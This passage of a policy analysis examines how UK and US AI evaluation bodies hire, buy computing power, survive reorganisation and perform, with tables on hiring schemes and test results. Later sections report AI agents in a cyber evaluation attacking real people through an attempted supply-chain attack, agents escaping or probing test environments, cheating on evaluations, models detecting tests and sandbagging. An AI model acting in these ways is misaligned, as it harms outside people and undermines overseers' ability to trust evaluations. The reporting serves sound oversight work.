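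Officials can also avoid the federal lobbying restriction by earning less, because it applies only above a certain base salary. In *Closing the Revolving Door*, Joseph Kalmenovitz, Siddharth Vij and Kairong Xiao found that an unusual number of regulators earned just under that amount, especially in agencies whose staff had valuable outside options. Some apparently gave up pay to avoid the restriction. Raising testers' salaries could therefore bring them under a restriction that makes the job less attractive.

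A strict ban on joining any developer after leaving government would be expensive for the people an AI body most wants. A researcher who could earn $500,000 at a developer but accepts $200,000 in government gives up $600,000 over two years. If the ban meant a third year at $200,000, the loss would rise by half, to $900,000. For someone serving four years, it would rise by a quarter, from $1.2 million to $1.5 million.

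Longer terms therefore make cooling-off rules easier to bear and preserve more institutional memory. A narrower rule may be better still, such as taking testers off a company's models as soon as they begin job talks with that company and having a colleague recheck their recent work. This would place little burden on testers, but it would work only if they disclosed the talks and the unit had a second expert in the same field.

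### Which schemes lasted

The table sorts the schemes by outcome. A dash means there is no good public figure.

| Scheme | Posts allowed and filled | Time to hire | Length of stay | Main reason for the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Filled and lasted** | | | | |
| DARPA | 140 special posts allowed; about 100 programme managers by all routes | — | Usually 3–5 years | Managers control money and projects |
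| ARPA-E | 70–120 allowed | — | 3 years, renewable | Programme directors have similar authority |
| Financial regulators' pay | Whole workforce | — | No fixed term | No end date and no case-by-case approval |
| FDA Cures Act hiring | About 80 in the early years, more later | — | — | The FDA widened the range of jobs |
| NSF visiting scientists | 184 full-time in 2012 | — | Up to 4 years | Universities kept their jobs open; NSF planned deep cuts in 2025 |
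| **Filled and lapsed** | | | | |
| IRS critical pay | 40 at a time; 168 posts filled in 1998–2013 | 6–8 weeks | Up to 4 years; some stayed on | Congress let the power expire |
| **Largely unused or far below target** | | | | |
| Government-wide critical pay | 800 allowed; 4 filled in 2015 | Weeks to months for approval alone | — | Outside approval and better alternatives |
| DHS cyber system | Several hundred, against an estimate of 2,000 | 6 months for the first hire | — | Seven years of design, then slow clearance |
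| Senior scientist expansion | 2,000 places; new powers unused by May 2020 | — | — | The health department had not put them into practice |
| **Too early to judge** | | | | |
| US Tech Force | About 500 of 1,000 | Often months | 2-year terms | Slow onboarding |

The most useful comparison is between the two kinds of critical pay, because both offered high salaries to similar people. The IRS could approve its own appointments and filled its posts, while agencies that needed permission from two other offices mostly didn't apply. But only the IRS's power had an expiry date. An AI body would do best with authority to make its own appointments, regular audits afterwards, and no expiry date, so that legislators wouldn't have to renew the scheme.

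## Do separate units and special buying rules last?

A unit that can hire specialists quickly may still wait months for the computers they need, because it must follow the same purchasing and budget rules as the rest of government. Governments have tried giving expert units control over money, a separate legal identity or exemption from purchasing law. Of five well-known British and American units that began with such freedoms, only one still has them in full.

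### How long it takes to buy computing power

Suppose the UK institute wants to rent £3 million of cloud computing to test a new generation of models. Central government contracts for services worth more than about £135,000 normally fall under the Procurement Act 2023, which sets minimum times for some steps. The other times in the table are assumptions, because each department runs its own approvals.

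| Step | What happens | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Researchers estimate how many chips they need and for how long | 2 weeks | Assumption |
| Business case | Officials compare options, confirm the budget and get approval from finance, and sometimes from the Treasury | 6 weeks | Assumption |
| Security approval | Specialists check where the supplier will keep the data and who could reach it | 4 weeks | Assumption |
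| Tender | The department publishes a notice and suppliers prepare bids | 25 days | Legal minimum for electronic bids, if all the documents are ready |
| Assessment | Officials score the bids | 4 weeks | Assumption |
| Standstill | The department names the winner and waits in case a loser objects | 8 working days | Legal minimum |
| Contract and set-up | Lawyers finish the contract and engineers connect the system | 2 weeks | Assumption |

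The whole purchase takes about 23 weeks, of which the legal minimums account for only five. It could easily take longer. From 2012, the Cabinet Office aimed to complete all but the most complex purchases within 120 working days (24 weeks) of the public notice. At that pace, this purchase would take about 38 weeks. Open-weight models trail closed ones by only four to seven months on cyber tests, so the abilities the computers were meant to test might become freely available before the computers arrive.

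The law already allows several shortcuts. The minimum time for submitting bids drops to 10 days when the need is urgent, and a framework such as G-Cloud, the government's list of cloud suppliers, can remove the need for a new tender. The Act also exempts some contracts for research and some that affect national security. An evaluation body may therefore have more legal freedom than its officials use. Even complete exemption from the Act would not shorten the first 12 weeks of the example, because the department's own approvals cause that delay.

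A testing body also needs its money in the right budget. The Treasury gives departments one budget for capital spending, such as buying a supercomputer, and another for day-to-day spending, such as renting cloud services. A department normally needs the Treasury's consent to move money from the capital budget to the day-to-day one. A testing body could therefore have enough money to buy chips for next year but too little to rent the ones it needs this month. Research often counts as capital spending, which gives a research institute more flexibility than a policy team.

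### What the UK institute has done about delays

The institute originally planned to get computing power by sharing a national machine. DSIT named Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol, as part of the country's AI Research Resource, and the government promised the institute priority access. Ministers chose Bristol as the site in September 2023. A small first phase was running by May 2024, but the full £225 million system did not open until July 2025, when the institute was 20 months old. That was quick for a supercomputer but slow compared with the development of AI models.

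Later machines depended on money that the government had announced but not budgeted for. In August 2024 the new Labour government dropped its predecessor's plans to spend £500 million on the AI Research Resource and £800 million on a supercomputer in Edinburgh. Five months later, in its response to the *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, it accepted a recommendation to expand public computing capacity at least twentyfold by 2030. In June 2025 it revived the Edinburgh project with up to £750 million.

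These reversals probably hurt the institute's testing less than its research. Developers usually run unreleased models on their own servers, so testers can access them remotely. The institute needs its own chips mainly to run open-weight models and to do safety research that requires access to a model's internal workings.

The institute has built its own tools, such as Inspect, to avoid some software purchases. Its security engineering team and chief information security officer can also prepare a case for approval before another part of government sees it. But getting software approved still meant managing relationships across government, according to the March 2026 advert *Deputy Director, Talent & Operations*, so the institute evidently could not approve everything itself.

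The successful candidate would also have to make sure that the institute "lands on its annual budget". In government this usually means avoiding a large underspend as well as an overspend, because finance officials may conclude that a unit with money left over had too much. Live finance dashboards should help managers notice a delayed purchase in time to use the money elsewhere. The institute publishes no figures on how long purchases and software approvals take, so it is unclear whether buying has become faster.

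The institute's move to the Cabinet Office in July 2026 could help with some of these delays. In the same reorganisation, the Cabinet Office announced a new OneGov Delivery Agency, which will run the Government Recruitment Service and security vetting at arm's length. The institute now shares a parent department with both services, which affect how soon its recruits can start. But changing departments usually brings new approval panels, which have to learn why an AI tester needs unusual software.

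### The Government Digital Service

The Government Digital Service (GDS) had more power than any AI evaluation body in Britain or America has had. The British government set it up in the Cabinet Office in 2011, after the entrepreneur Martha Lane Fox called for a central team with control over departments' websites. Its first head was Mike Bracken, who had run digital development at the Guardian. In 2012 it launched GOV.UK, which replaced hundreds of government websites.

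GDS's power came from control over other departments' spending. Departments needed central approval for digital services costing more than £100,000 and for other technology costing more than £5 million, so GDS staff could stop a bad contract before anyone signed it. The National Audit Office (NAO), which audits the government for Parliament, reported an estimate that these controls saved about £1.3 billion in the five years to April 2016.

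Departments disliked asking permission, and GDS relied on Francis Maude, the Cabinet Office minister, to support it when they complained. Maude left the post after the May 2015 election. Bracken resigned that summer, and several senior colleagues, including his deputy, Tom Loosemore, left within months. The Conservatives had stayed in power, so no new party was dismantling its predecessor's project.

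GDS kept its funding, with the Treasury giving it £450 million over four years in November 2015. But in *Digital transformation in government* (2017), the NAO found that GDS had struggled to redefine its role as it grew, that its responsibilities had become too broad, and that it was unclear who was accountable for what. The NAO credited GDS's early success partly to strong controls, and noted that GDS was moving towards a more consultative approach. By then Kevin Cunnington led GDS. He came from the Department for Work and Pensions, one of the large departments whose projects GDS had been set up to challenge.

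Verify, GDS's system for proving a person's identity online, showed the limits of persuasion. The plan was for 25 million people to use it by 2020. By February 2019 only 3.6 million had signed up, according to an NAO investigation, and the tax authority had kept its own login system. In *Digital Government* (2019), the Commons Science and Technology Committee concluded that the government's digital progress had slowed, and linked this to the loss of political leadership after Maude left.

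Ministers then reorganised GDS repeatedly. Data policy moved to the culture department in 2018. In 2021 a new Central Digital and Data Office took over strategy and the spending controls, leaving GDS mainly with shared products such as GOV.UK. Both units moved to DSIT in July 2024 and merged back together in January 2025. Eighteen months later the Cabinet Office announced that GDS would move to the enlarged culture department, while the Cabinet Office would lead on the use of AI across the civil service.

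GDS therefore began to lose influence when it lost a sponsor, and lost more when it was absorbed. It still employs capable people and runs services that millions use, so a unit can lose authority without collapsing. The same could happen to an evaluation body if its budget grew while ministers took less notice of its findings.

### Two American digital units

The United States created two digital units in 2014. 18F belonged to the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles buildings and purchasing for the federal government. The US Digital Service (USDS) was based in the White House budget office and grew out of the effort to fix HealthCare.gov, the health insurance website that failed at its launch in 2013. Both recruited technologists for terms of up to four years.

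18F was supposed to cover its costs by charging other agencies for its work. GSA's inspector general found in *Evaluation of 18F* (2016) that the unit had lost $31.66 million since its launch. A second review, in February 2017, found that 18F had not submitted 100 of the 116 software products it used to GSA's technology office for approval. Nobody responsible for GSA's security had checked those products, which could have exposed government data, though 18F's engineers may well have thought the approval process was too slow for modern software.

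GSA had already placed 18F in a larger technology division, and in 2017 it moved that division into its main purchasing service. 18F was therefore partly absorbed within about three years of its launch. But it kept working, and both 18F and USDS survived Donald Trump's first term.

USDS and 18F did not survive the start of Trump's second term. On 20 January 2025, Trump renamed USDS the US DOGE Service and made it the base for Elon Musk's cost-cutting programme. About 40 staff from before the change lost their jobs in mid-February. Another 21 resigned together later that month, saying they would not use their skills to compromise government systems. On 1 March, GSA closed 18F overnight and told staff that the administration considered their work non-critical.

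Neither unit had a founding statute, so the administration could change them without asking Congress. The changes came within six weeks of the inauguration, when both units were about ten years old, so age explains the changes poorly. A change of party doesn't fully explain them either, since the same president had kept both units in 2017. By the end of 2025 the government was recruiting engineers again through Tech Force, but it had dispersed two teams that already knew how agencies worked.

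### A taskforce and a protected agency

The British government created the Vaccine Taskforce in April 2020 for one urgent job, to find and buy COVID-19 vaccines. The venture capitalist Kate Bingham agreed to lead it for six months, reporting directly to Prime Minister Boris Johnson. Its team combined scientists, industry specialists and civil servants, and a small panel of ministers approved its purchases. By December it had deals for seven possible vaccines, and Britain had become the first country to start vaccinating with a fully tested one.

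Bingham left at the end of 2020. In October 2022 the government divided the taskforce's work between the UK Health Security Agency and the Office for Life Sciences. The next month, Bingham told MPs that officials had let much of the taskforce's expertise and its relationships with industry disappear. The taskforce lost its freedoms when it was absorbed, as ministers had partly intended. They had accepted unusual risks because people were dying, and such arrangements are much harder to justify once the emergency ends.

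The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) had the opposite design. It funds ambitious research and borrows heavily from DARPA. Parliament created it by an Act in February 2022 and it began work in January 2023 with £800 million for its first few years. The Act gives it several protections:

- It is exempt from the usual purchasing rules and from the Freedom of Information Act.
- It may give weight to the large benefits of success when a project is likely to fail.
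- Ministers can give it directions only on grounds of national security.
- They cannot use their power to dissolve it for ten years.

ARIA has kept these freedoms through a change of governing party in 2024 and the break-up of its parent department in 2026. In November 2026 Cavanaugh and Camilleri proposed that the UK institute develop research on AI verification in partnership with ARIA. But ARIA is still younger than GDS was when Maude left, and its Act protects its existence more than its budget, so a hostile government could cut its funding without changing the law.

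| Unit | Special freedom | What became of it | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDS | Control over other departments' technology spending | Weaker from 2015; controls moved to another office in 2021 | Loss of a sponsor, then absorption |
| 18F | Fixed-term hiring, fees from other agencies, its own choice of software | Tighter control by 2017; closed in March 2025 | Some absorption, then a change of government |
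| US Digital Service | Fixed-term hiring and backing from the White House | New name and purpose in January 2025 | Change of government |
| Vaccine Taskforce | Direct line to the prime minister and fast approval of purchases | Split between two health bodies in October 2022 | Planned absorption after the emergency |
| ARIA | Exemptions in its founding Act | Still in place in late 2026 | Not lost |

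The five cases suggest that statute helps these arrangements last, but they are too few to prove much. Parliament may have protected ARIA because ministers already wanted it to last, and ARIA does not threaten anyone. GDS told departments they could not go ahead with projects, which is closer to an evaluation body's job of telling a developer or a minister that a model is dangerous.

### Which legal form would suit an evaluation body

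A directorate inside a ministry is the quickest form to create. The UK institute began as a taskforce in April 2023 and was building tests within months, whereas ARIA opened nearly three years after the government first promised money for such an agency in March 2020. A directorate also has easy access to ministers and to secret information. But a prime minister can move or close it without asking Parliament.

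The government could instead make the institute an executive agency, an arm's-length body with its own chief executive and accounts but no separate legal identity. The institute could then hold its own delegated budget, and might approve a £3 million purchase without a departmental panel. But its staff would remain civil servants, so it would still need hiring exceptions, and ministers could still close it. In August 2020, during the pandemic, ministers announced the end of Public Health England, an executive agency, and it closed just over a year later.

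A body that Parliament creates by statute can employ people outside the civil service, as ARIA does. If the UK institute became such a body, it would no longer need the Civil Service Commission's permission for senior appointments. Closing it would also be slower and more public. When the government decided in March 2025 to abolish NHS England, which ran the health service under a 2012 Act, it needed a new law. Passing a law gives critics time to object, but a government with a large majority can usually get its way.

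Separation has drawbacks for a testing body. An institute outside the ministry would need new arrangements for handling intelligence, and might lose the direct access to the prime minister that attracts some of its researchers. It could also be more vulnerable at first, as independent New Deal agencies were for about their first five and a half years. The UK institute would reach that age in spring 2029, but evidence from American agencies founded in the 1930s isn't enough to determine the right date for a British reform.

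An expiry date with a review can be added to any of these forms. It stops a body from continuing out of habit, and it gives ministers a reason to accept unusual freedoms in the first place. The danger lies in frequent renewals. If a permission has a 90 per cent chance of surviving each renewal and comes up every two years, its chance of surviving five renewals is:

0.9⁵ = 0.59, or 59 per cent

A unit that depends on three such permissions, for hiring, pay and purchasing, faces 15 renewals in the same period. If the decisions are independent, the chance of keeping all three is 0.9¹⁵, or about 21 per cent. If a single review after ten years covered all three and had the same odds as one renewal, the chance would be 90 per cent. A ten-year review might be harder to pass than a two-year one, but frequent renewals would be safer for the unit only if the chance of passing the ten-year review were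 below 21 per cent.

The most useful immediate change for the UK institute is probably a written delegation from the Cabinet Office, letting the institute spend an agreed budget on computing and approve low-risk software itself, with audits afterwards. This would deal with the longest part of the purchasing delay without legislation. But it would depend on the Cabinet Office's goodwill, so a statute with a review after about ten years would be a sensible next step.

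### What accountability would cost

Purchasing rules prevent abuses, as Britain found when it suspended normal competition to buy protective equipment in 2020. Officials set up a high-priority lane for suppliers recommended by ministers, MPs and senior officials. The NAO found that 47 of the 493 suppliers in that lane won contracts (about 10%), compared with 104 of 14,892 in the ordinary lane (about 0.7%). The High Court ruled in 2022 that the lane was unlawful. A similar exemption would be risky in a field as small as AI testing.

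Exempting an evaluation body from freedom of information law would also remove one of the few ways to detect its decline. Without freedom of information requests, outsiders would not know about DSIT's 2024 appointments by exception or the reason for i.AI's underspend. ARIA's supporters argued that requests would burden a small team, although DARPA has always had to answer them under the American equivalent. An institute with ARIA's exemption could be losing its technical edge for years before outsiders had any evidence of it.

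Secrecy about particular findings is easier to justify, because a report on how to make a weapon with an AI model could help someone do it. The law already exempts information whose release would damage national security or commercial interests. A statute for the institute could keep those exemptions and require the institute to publish its staff turnover, hiring times and purchasing times. The statute could also let the NAO, which already audits ARIA's accounts, examine the institute's purchases after they are made.

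### Plans for a statutory footing

"Statutory footing" can mean two different reforms. One establishes a body in law, so that ministers cannot easily abolish it, and the other gives it power over AI companies. A government could do either without the other, but British proposals have often combined them.

Labour's early plan was for a DSIT AI bill that would make companies' voluntary safety commitments binding and turn the UK institute into an arm's-length body, according to media reports cited in the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*. ControlAI, a campaign group, wants to go further and make the institute an independent regulator that can enforce safety standards. It says the government has already promised to give the institute statutory status. But when a peer asked about binding regulatory functions in October 2025, the minister replied that existing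 regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use, according to the written answer *AI Security Institute*.

*Tony Blair Institute AI safety work*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes giving a national AI safety laboratory freedom to operate by modelling its legislation and funding on ARIA's. It argues that an ordinary public laboratory would fail for the same reasons as existing ones, and that funding no laboratory would be better than funding one too weak to matter globally. The laboratory would be led by a technical expert and have strong information security. The ARIA model suits the purchasing and hiring problems well, but it would also carry over the weaknesses in ARIA's accountability unless Parliament changed them.

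The case for powers over companies grew stronger in the autumn of 2026. In September the White House asked leading developers to withhold new models from the UK institute until American agencies had reviewed them, according to a Politico report that Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite. The institute regained access after 17 days. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee argued for protecting both voluntary cooperation and the institute's access to talent. It also wanted the government, accountable to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept. The institute could then supply evidence without becoming the regulator.

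A British law might not have prevented the September interruption. The committee noted that most of the advanced models come from American and Chinese firms outside the UK's jurisdiction. Parliament could fine a company or keep its model off the British market, but an American developer given conflicting instructions by London and Washington would probably follow Washington's. Legal powers would be more useful against a company that simply found testing inconvenient.

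Mandatory access could also weaken the institute's incentive to do good work, because companies could no longer respond to poor work by ending their cooperation. Companies might also tell testers less about a model's problems if admitting them could lead to a penalty. Regular publication and outside review could replace some of the pressure that voluntary access provides.

The US AI Security and Innovation Act would separate the centre's legal existence from enforcement more clearly. The House Science Committee's text (2026) would give the Commerce Secretary 60 days to establish the centre by law inside NIST. The committee approved the bill on 25 June, a week after its introduction, according to FYI's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). For five years, the bill would bar other agencies from using the centre to create new enforcement, according to the bill-tracking site PolicyRisk.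 A study of moving the centre out of NIST would be optional, so a Commerce Secretary who liked the present arrangement could skip the study.

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a larger body with a role in emergencies. It argues that occasional consultation with companies and self-reporting by them cannot replace sustained, independent assessment. A statute or a wider mandate would not by itself give the American centre the money it lacks.

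British ministers have promised action on AI without committing to a new legal form for the institute. On 12 October, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the government would "legislate wherever necessary", according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). Measures under consideration included reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill regime. On 30 November, Burnham told MPs that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks, perhaps from inside their laboratories. He also praised Rishi Sunak, a Conservative predecessor, for founding the institute, according to the transcript in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026).

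Support from both main parties gives the institute some of the protection that GDS lost when Maude left, but that support still depends on individuals. When Jade Leung stepped down as the prime minister's AI adviser in September, the Cabinet Office said only that it would appoint a successor in due course. If ministers want the institute's freedoms to outlast its current supporters, they will find it easier to write those freedoms into law while the supporters are still in office.

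## Has the AI bodies' work got better or worse so far?

The UK institute's published work became broader and more demanding between 2024 and 2026, and the institute has reported serious weaknesses in its own methods. There is no good public evidence on whether the institute became faster. The American centre has published much less, and its published tests have shifted from unreleased American models to Chinese models.

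Published work is the most direct evidence outsiders have of the bodies' technical edge, but it is only a sample of what they do. Until December 2025, the AI Security Institute shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*.

### More people on each model

The blog counts below come from the AI Security Institute's own list and include announcements as well as research.

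| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models tested since founding | 16 (November) | More than 30 (December) | No newer total |
| Technical staff | More than 30 (May) | — | More than 100 (March) |
| Blog posts | 23 | 33 | 41 (to 26 October) |
| Published two-country tests with the American centre | Two American models, before release | None listed | One Chinese model |

The institute tested 16 models in its first year and about as many in its second, while its technical staff roughly tripled in under two years. It therefore had more technical staff for each model it tested. This may have allowed deeper testing, or the larger organisation may have needed more people to do the same work.

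The 2025 results favour the first explanation. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares models' scores with those of PhD scientists on more than 280 open-ended biology questions and a similar number in chemistry. Institute staff also had models write instructions for laboratory procedures, and confirmed in a laboratory that some of the instructions worked. In another study, people without a scientific background tried to write a workable plan for a virus experiment. The odds of success were 4.7 times as high for those using AI as for those with only the internet (plausible range 2.8 to 7.9).

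| Test | Earlier result | 2025 result |
|---|---|---|
| Apprentice-level cyber tasks completed | Just over 10% (early 2024) | 50% |
| Software tasks that take a person at least an hour | Under 5% (late 2023) | Over 40% |
| Simplified tasks in which a model copies itself to other computers | 5% (2023) | 60% |
| Biology questions, compared with PhD-level scientists | About 40% below (2022) | Up to 60% above |

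These figures measure the models' progress and would look much the same if the testers had learned nothing in two years. But they show that the tests were still hard enough to distinguish one generation of models from the next. The scientists scored 38 per cent on the biology questions, so a model that did 60 per cent better would have scored about 61 per cent, leaving room for later models to score higher.

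The number of posts is weaker evidence. Between 23 July and 28 September 2026, just after the government broke up DSIT, the institute published only two posts, compared with four or five in the same weeks of 2025. It then published seven in four weeks. The reorganisation, summer holidays or the accident described below could explain the temporary drop.

### Speed and missed problems

The institute doesn't publish when it receives a model or when it reports to ministers, so outsiders can't calculate how long its testing takes. They can sometimes see how long after a model's release the public report appeared. In 2024 the two countries published their joint reports 28 days after Anthropic released its upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 13 days after OpenAI released o1. In 2026 the American centre published its report on GLM-5.2 31 days after the model's release. The testers had the first two models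 before release but could start on GLM-5.2 only afterwards, so these gaps don't show that testing has slowed.

Problems that developers missed are also hard to count. The institute found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it tested, but the Trends Report doesn't separate those found before release from those found later, or give the number that developers already knew about. The report did find that one model's safeguards took experts 40 times as much effort to break as those of a model released six months earlier. If safeguards keep improving like that, a skilled team could find fewer problems each year without getting worse.

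The best public example comes from OpenAI, which wrote in September 2025 that the American centre had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer. An attacker who combined them could have taken over the systems the agent was using. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. It also credited the UK institute with more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. These findings fit the definition of technical edge very well, although OpenAI chose which ones to disclose and had an interest in showing that it cooperates with governments.

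### Mistakes the institute found in its own work

In 2026 the institute published several findings that cast doubt on its earlier results. Testers normally cap how much computing power an AI agent can use on a task, and the institute showed that raising the cap changed both the measured ability and the apparent speed of progress. Some earlier scores were therefore probably too low.

In July the institute reported cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. A model cheats when it gets the right answer without doing the work, for example by finding the solution somewhere it shouldn't have looked. Cheating makes a score too high, while the other problem makes it too low, so a tester who corrected only one could make the result less accurate.

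The institute also revised its estimate of how fast cyber abilities were growing. The Trends Report estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling about every eight months, which it gave as an upper bound on the doubling time. By May 2026 the institute had found that the doubling was getting faster and that recent models were ahead of its previous trends. This revision is some evidence that the institute has kept its judgment, since a body that had lost it might have kept publishing the old figure.

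Its worst published failure also came in 2026, when AI agents in a routine cyber evaluation took sustained action against real people and organisations without permission. An investigation published in October examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people rely on.

The institute's researchers evidently understood this kind of danger before its procedures were good enough to contain it. In March the institute had released a test of whether agents could break out of the closed environments that testers run them in. In April it had described how an agent inside one of its own environments worked out the institute's name, part of its research history and the identity of a human operator.

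The response included a public incident report and new security measures, with more still to do in October. The institute also tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in simulations and found that it attempted supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. These steps suggest that the institute learns from accidents. But the new security measures also fit Downs's account of how mistakes produce rules, and if they slow every later test, the accident will have made the institute slower.

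### Inspect

The institute's most widely used product is probably Inspect, the free testing software it released in April 2024. A test written in Inspect has a set of tasks, a procedure for the model to attempt them and a rule for scoring the results. Researchers can run the same test on many models without rewriting it, and others can repeat their work.

According to Ilott and Leung, other governments and some of the leading developers were using Inspect by November 2024. In its annual report for 2025–26, DSIT (2026) called Inspect an "international reference point" for AI evaluations but did not say how many users it had. METR, an independent evaluator, moved to Inspect from a testing system it had built itself. That is better evidence than DSIT's praise, since DSIT is the institute's parent department.

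The institute has added to Inspect as the models have changed. In November 2024 it released dozens of ready-made tests. In August 2025 it added tools for running agents in closed environments, and in 2026 it published a method for analysing transcripts, the long records of what an agent did. It also released separate tools that help testers check their reading of a transcript and stop a test once more runs would add little.

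Wide use of Inspect shows that the institute has good engineers, and it lets outsiders find faults in the code. It is weaker evidence of good judgment, since a team could write excellent software and still test for the wrong dangers. People may also keep using Inspect because their existing tests depend on it, so it could stay popular for years after the institute had lost its best staff.

### The American centre's narrower record

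After the two joint tests of 2024, the American centre published its next major report in September 2025, on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The centre compared them with American models on 19 benchmarks and found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were, on average, 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions.

The centre's July 2026 reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 don't seem to show technical decline. The models it reports on have changed, perhaps partly because of the June 2026 order to pause public reports. Outsiders therefore have little recent evidence of how well it tests unreleased American models, the work that matters most to its technical edge.

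### Seventeen days without new models

In July 2026 DSIT listed the UK institute's voluntary access agreements with the major developers among the year's achievements. Ten weeks later the White House interrupted those agreements by asking for American tests to come first.

Politico reported on 24 September that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for a US review of models before the UK AI Security Institute tested them, according to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. An official said the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1, which it was offering only to selected American organisations. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that this was the second time in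 a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model.

The administration then changed its mind. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that American developers could again give Britain early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The 17 days are the time between the two newspaper reports, but the real gap was probably longer because Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 before the first report appeared.

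The effect depended on the model. Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, so the institute could still test it much as a customer would, though with less information from the developer. It could not do this for Mythos 5.1. It continued with other work and published its GPT-6 Astra results on 28 September.

No staffing policy could have removed this limit. The official's reason for the request was that the developers were American companies, which would have been true however skilled the institute's testers were. Skill may have influenced how soon the restriction ended, since American officials also benefit from a good second opinion, but The Straits Times gave no reason for the reversal.

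A longer exclusion would probably damage the institute's technical edge. Testers learn by working with the newest models, and AISI uses "priority access to top models" to attract recruits. If the institute saw models only after release, it would lose that practice and some of its appeal to candidates. A 17-day delay is too short to have that effect, but it can use up most of the time for testing a model before release, and the next delay could be longer.

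### When a model suspects a test

Even with full access, testers have to consider whether a model behaves the same way in a test as it does in real use. A model may detect that a company in the task doesn't exist, or that the files are too tidy for a real office. If it then behaves better than it otherwise would, the test makes it look safer than it is.

The problem is worst for tests of misalignment. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK institute reported that in 96 per cent of cases a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Anthropic released that model on 9 November, so the institute was again receiving new models before release within about a month of the reversal.

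A model that considers whether it is being tested might still behave as it otherwise would, but testers can't easily tell, and checking can take many extra runs. To get 50 runs in which the model shows no suspicion, they need about 63 runs if it is suspicious 20 per cent of the time, and 1,250 if it is suspicious 96 per cent of the time. Even then, those 50 runs may be unusual, for example because the tasks were so simple that they gave the model little reason for suspicion.

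Tests of ability are less vulnerable, because a model that completes a difficult task has shown that it can. The danger is that a model may sandbag, or deliberately do badly. The institute found in 2025 that models could sometimes do this when told to, but it had no evidence of them doing it on their own. It also compared ten methods of detecting sandbagging.

An OpenAI researcher takes a much gloomier view in *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, arguing that future experiments will reveal almost nothing new about how models would behave without human constraints. This seems too strong, because investigators can also study what models do in real work for customers, where there are fewer signs of a test.

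But developers hold most of those records and can examine a model's internal workings more freely than outsiders can. Testing is harder for everyone when models detect signs of a test, and especially for an evaluation body that can only ask questions and read the answers. The institute may need deeper access than it did in 2024 to keep its edge, but it has no legal power to demand it.

### AI agents as extra staff

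An evaluation body that is short of specialists could give more of their work to AI agents. Three tests from 2026 reached different results on whether AI models have the judgment this would require.

| Test | What the models did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| TasteVal (Jaffe and Sherburn, October) | Chose experiments and drew conclusions on eight open-ended AI research tasks | Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of 24 experts on each task |
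| TASTE (Baig, Joren and Benton, August) | Picked the better of two safety research proposals, 92 times | The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time; the estimate for humans was 77% |
| Epoch AI's trial (November) | Did tasks from the research group's own work | None of six models met the standard for employees on any task |

The findings differ partly because the tests measure judgment differently. In TasteVal, a model runs an experiment, sees the result and chooses the next experiment, so it can correct a poor choice. In TASTE, it must predict which idea experts will prefer, with no result to learn from. Epoch AI assessed finished work and found that the models relied on first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings.

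TASTE also has only 92 pairs, so chance alone could move a score by about 10 percentage points in either direction, and 60 per cent is barely distinguishable from guessing. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November, two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it. By contrast, the efficiency measured in TasteVal had been doubling about every three months. Models are evidently improving quickly at research with clear feedback, but they have shown no sign yet of similar progress at judging proposals.

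An evaluation body needs both abilities. Agents can already run tests, repeat them and search long transcripts for odd behaviour. Deciding which danger to test for, or whether a failure came from the model or from poor tools, is closer to the work the models did badly. Epoch AI also found that models preferred their own output to better human work. That is a serious fault in an evaluator, and an awkward one if the model under test comes from the same developer.

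AI agents could help a small team complete more evaluations. As a rough example, suppose a specialist spends 100 hours on an evaluation, with 60 spent running tests and reading results and 40 spent designing and interpreting the tests. If agents cut the 60 hours to 12 but checking their work takes 10, the total falls to 62 hours, and the specialist can complete about 1.6 times as many evaluations. Even if the routine work took no specialist time and needed no checking, the limit would be 2.5 times, because the 40 hours of design and interpretation would remain.

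Developers can use the same agents, and stronger ones they haven't released. Agents could therefore help an evaluation body do much more work without improving its position relative to the companies it tests.

### The letter to the prime minister

On 29 November 2026 de Zoete and Burnikell sent Andy Burnham a letter about the growing risks of AI. They wrote that AI companies were increasingly using AI to build their next models, and that the prospect of systems improving themselves without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months". They believed that AI's abilities could, on the current course, advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, although they remained "highly uncertain". They also found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace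 human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

Burnham asked the institute to publish the letter and quoted it to a committee of MPs the next day. He also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and said he would put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027, according to the Prime Minister's Office (*We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The institute will publish details of proposed international standards before the G20's next meeting, in Miami.

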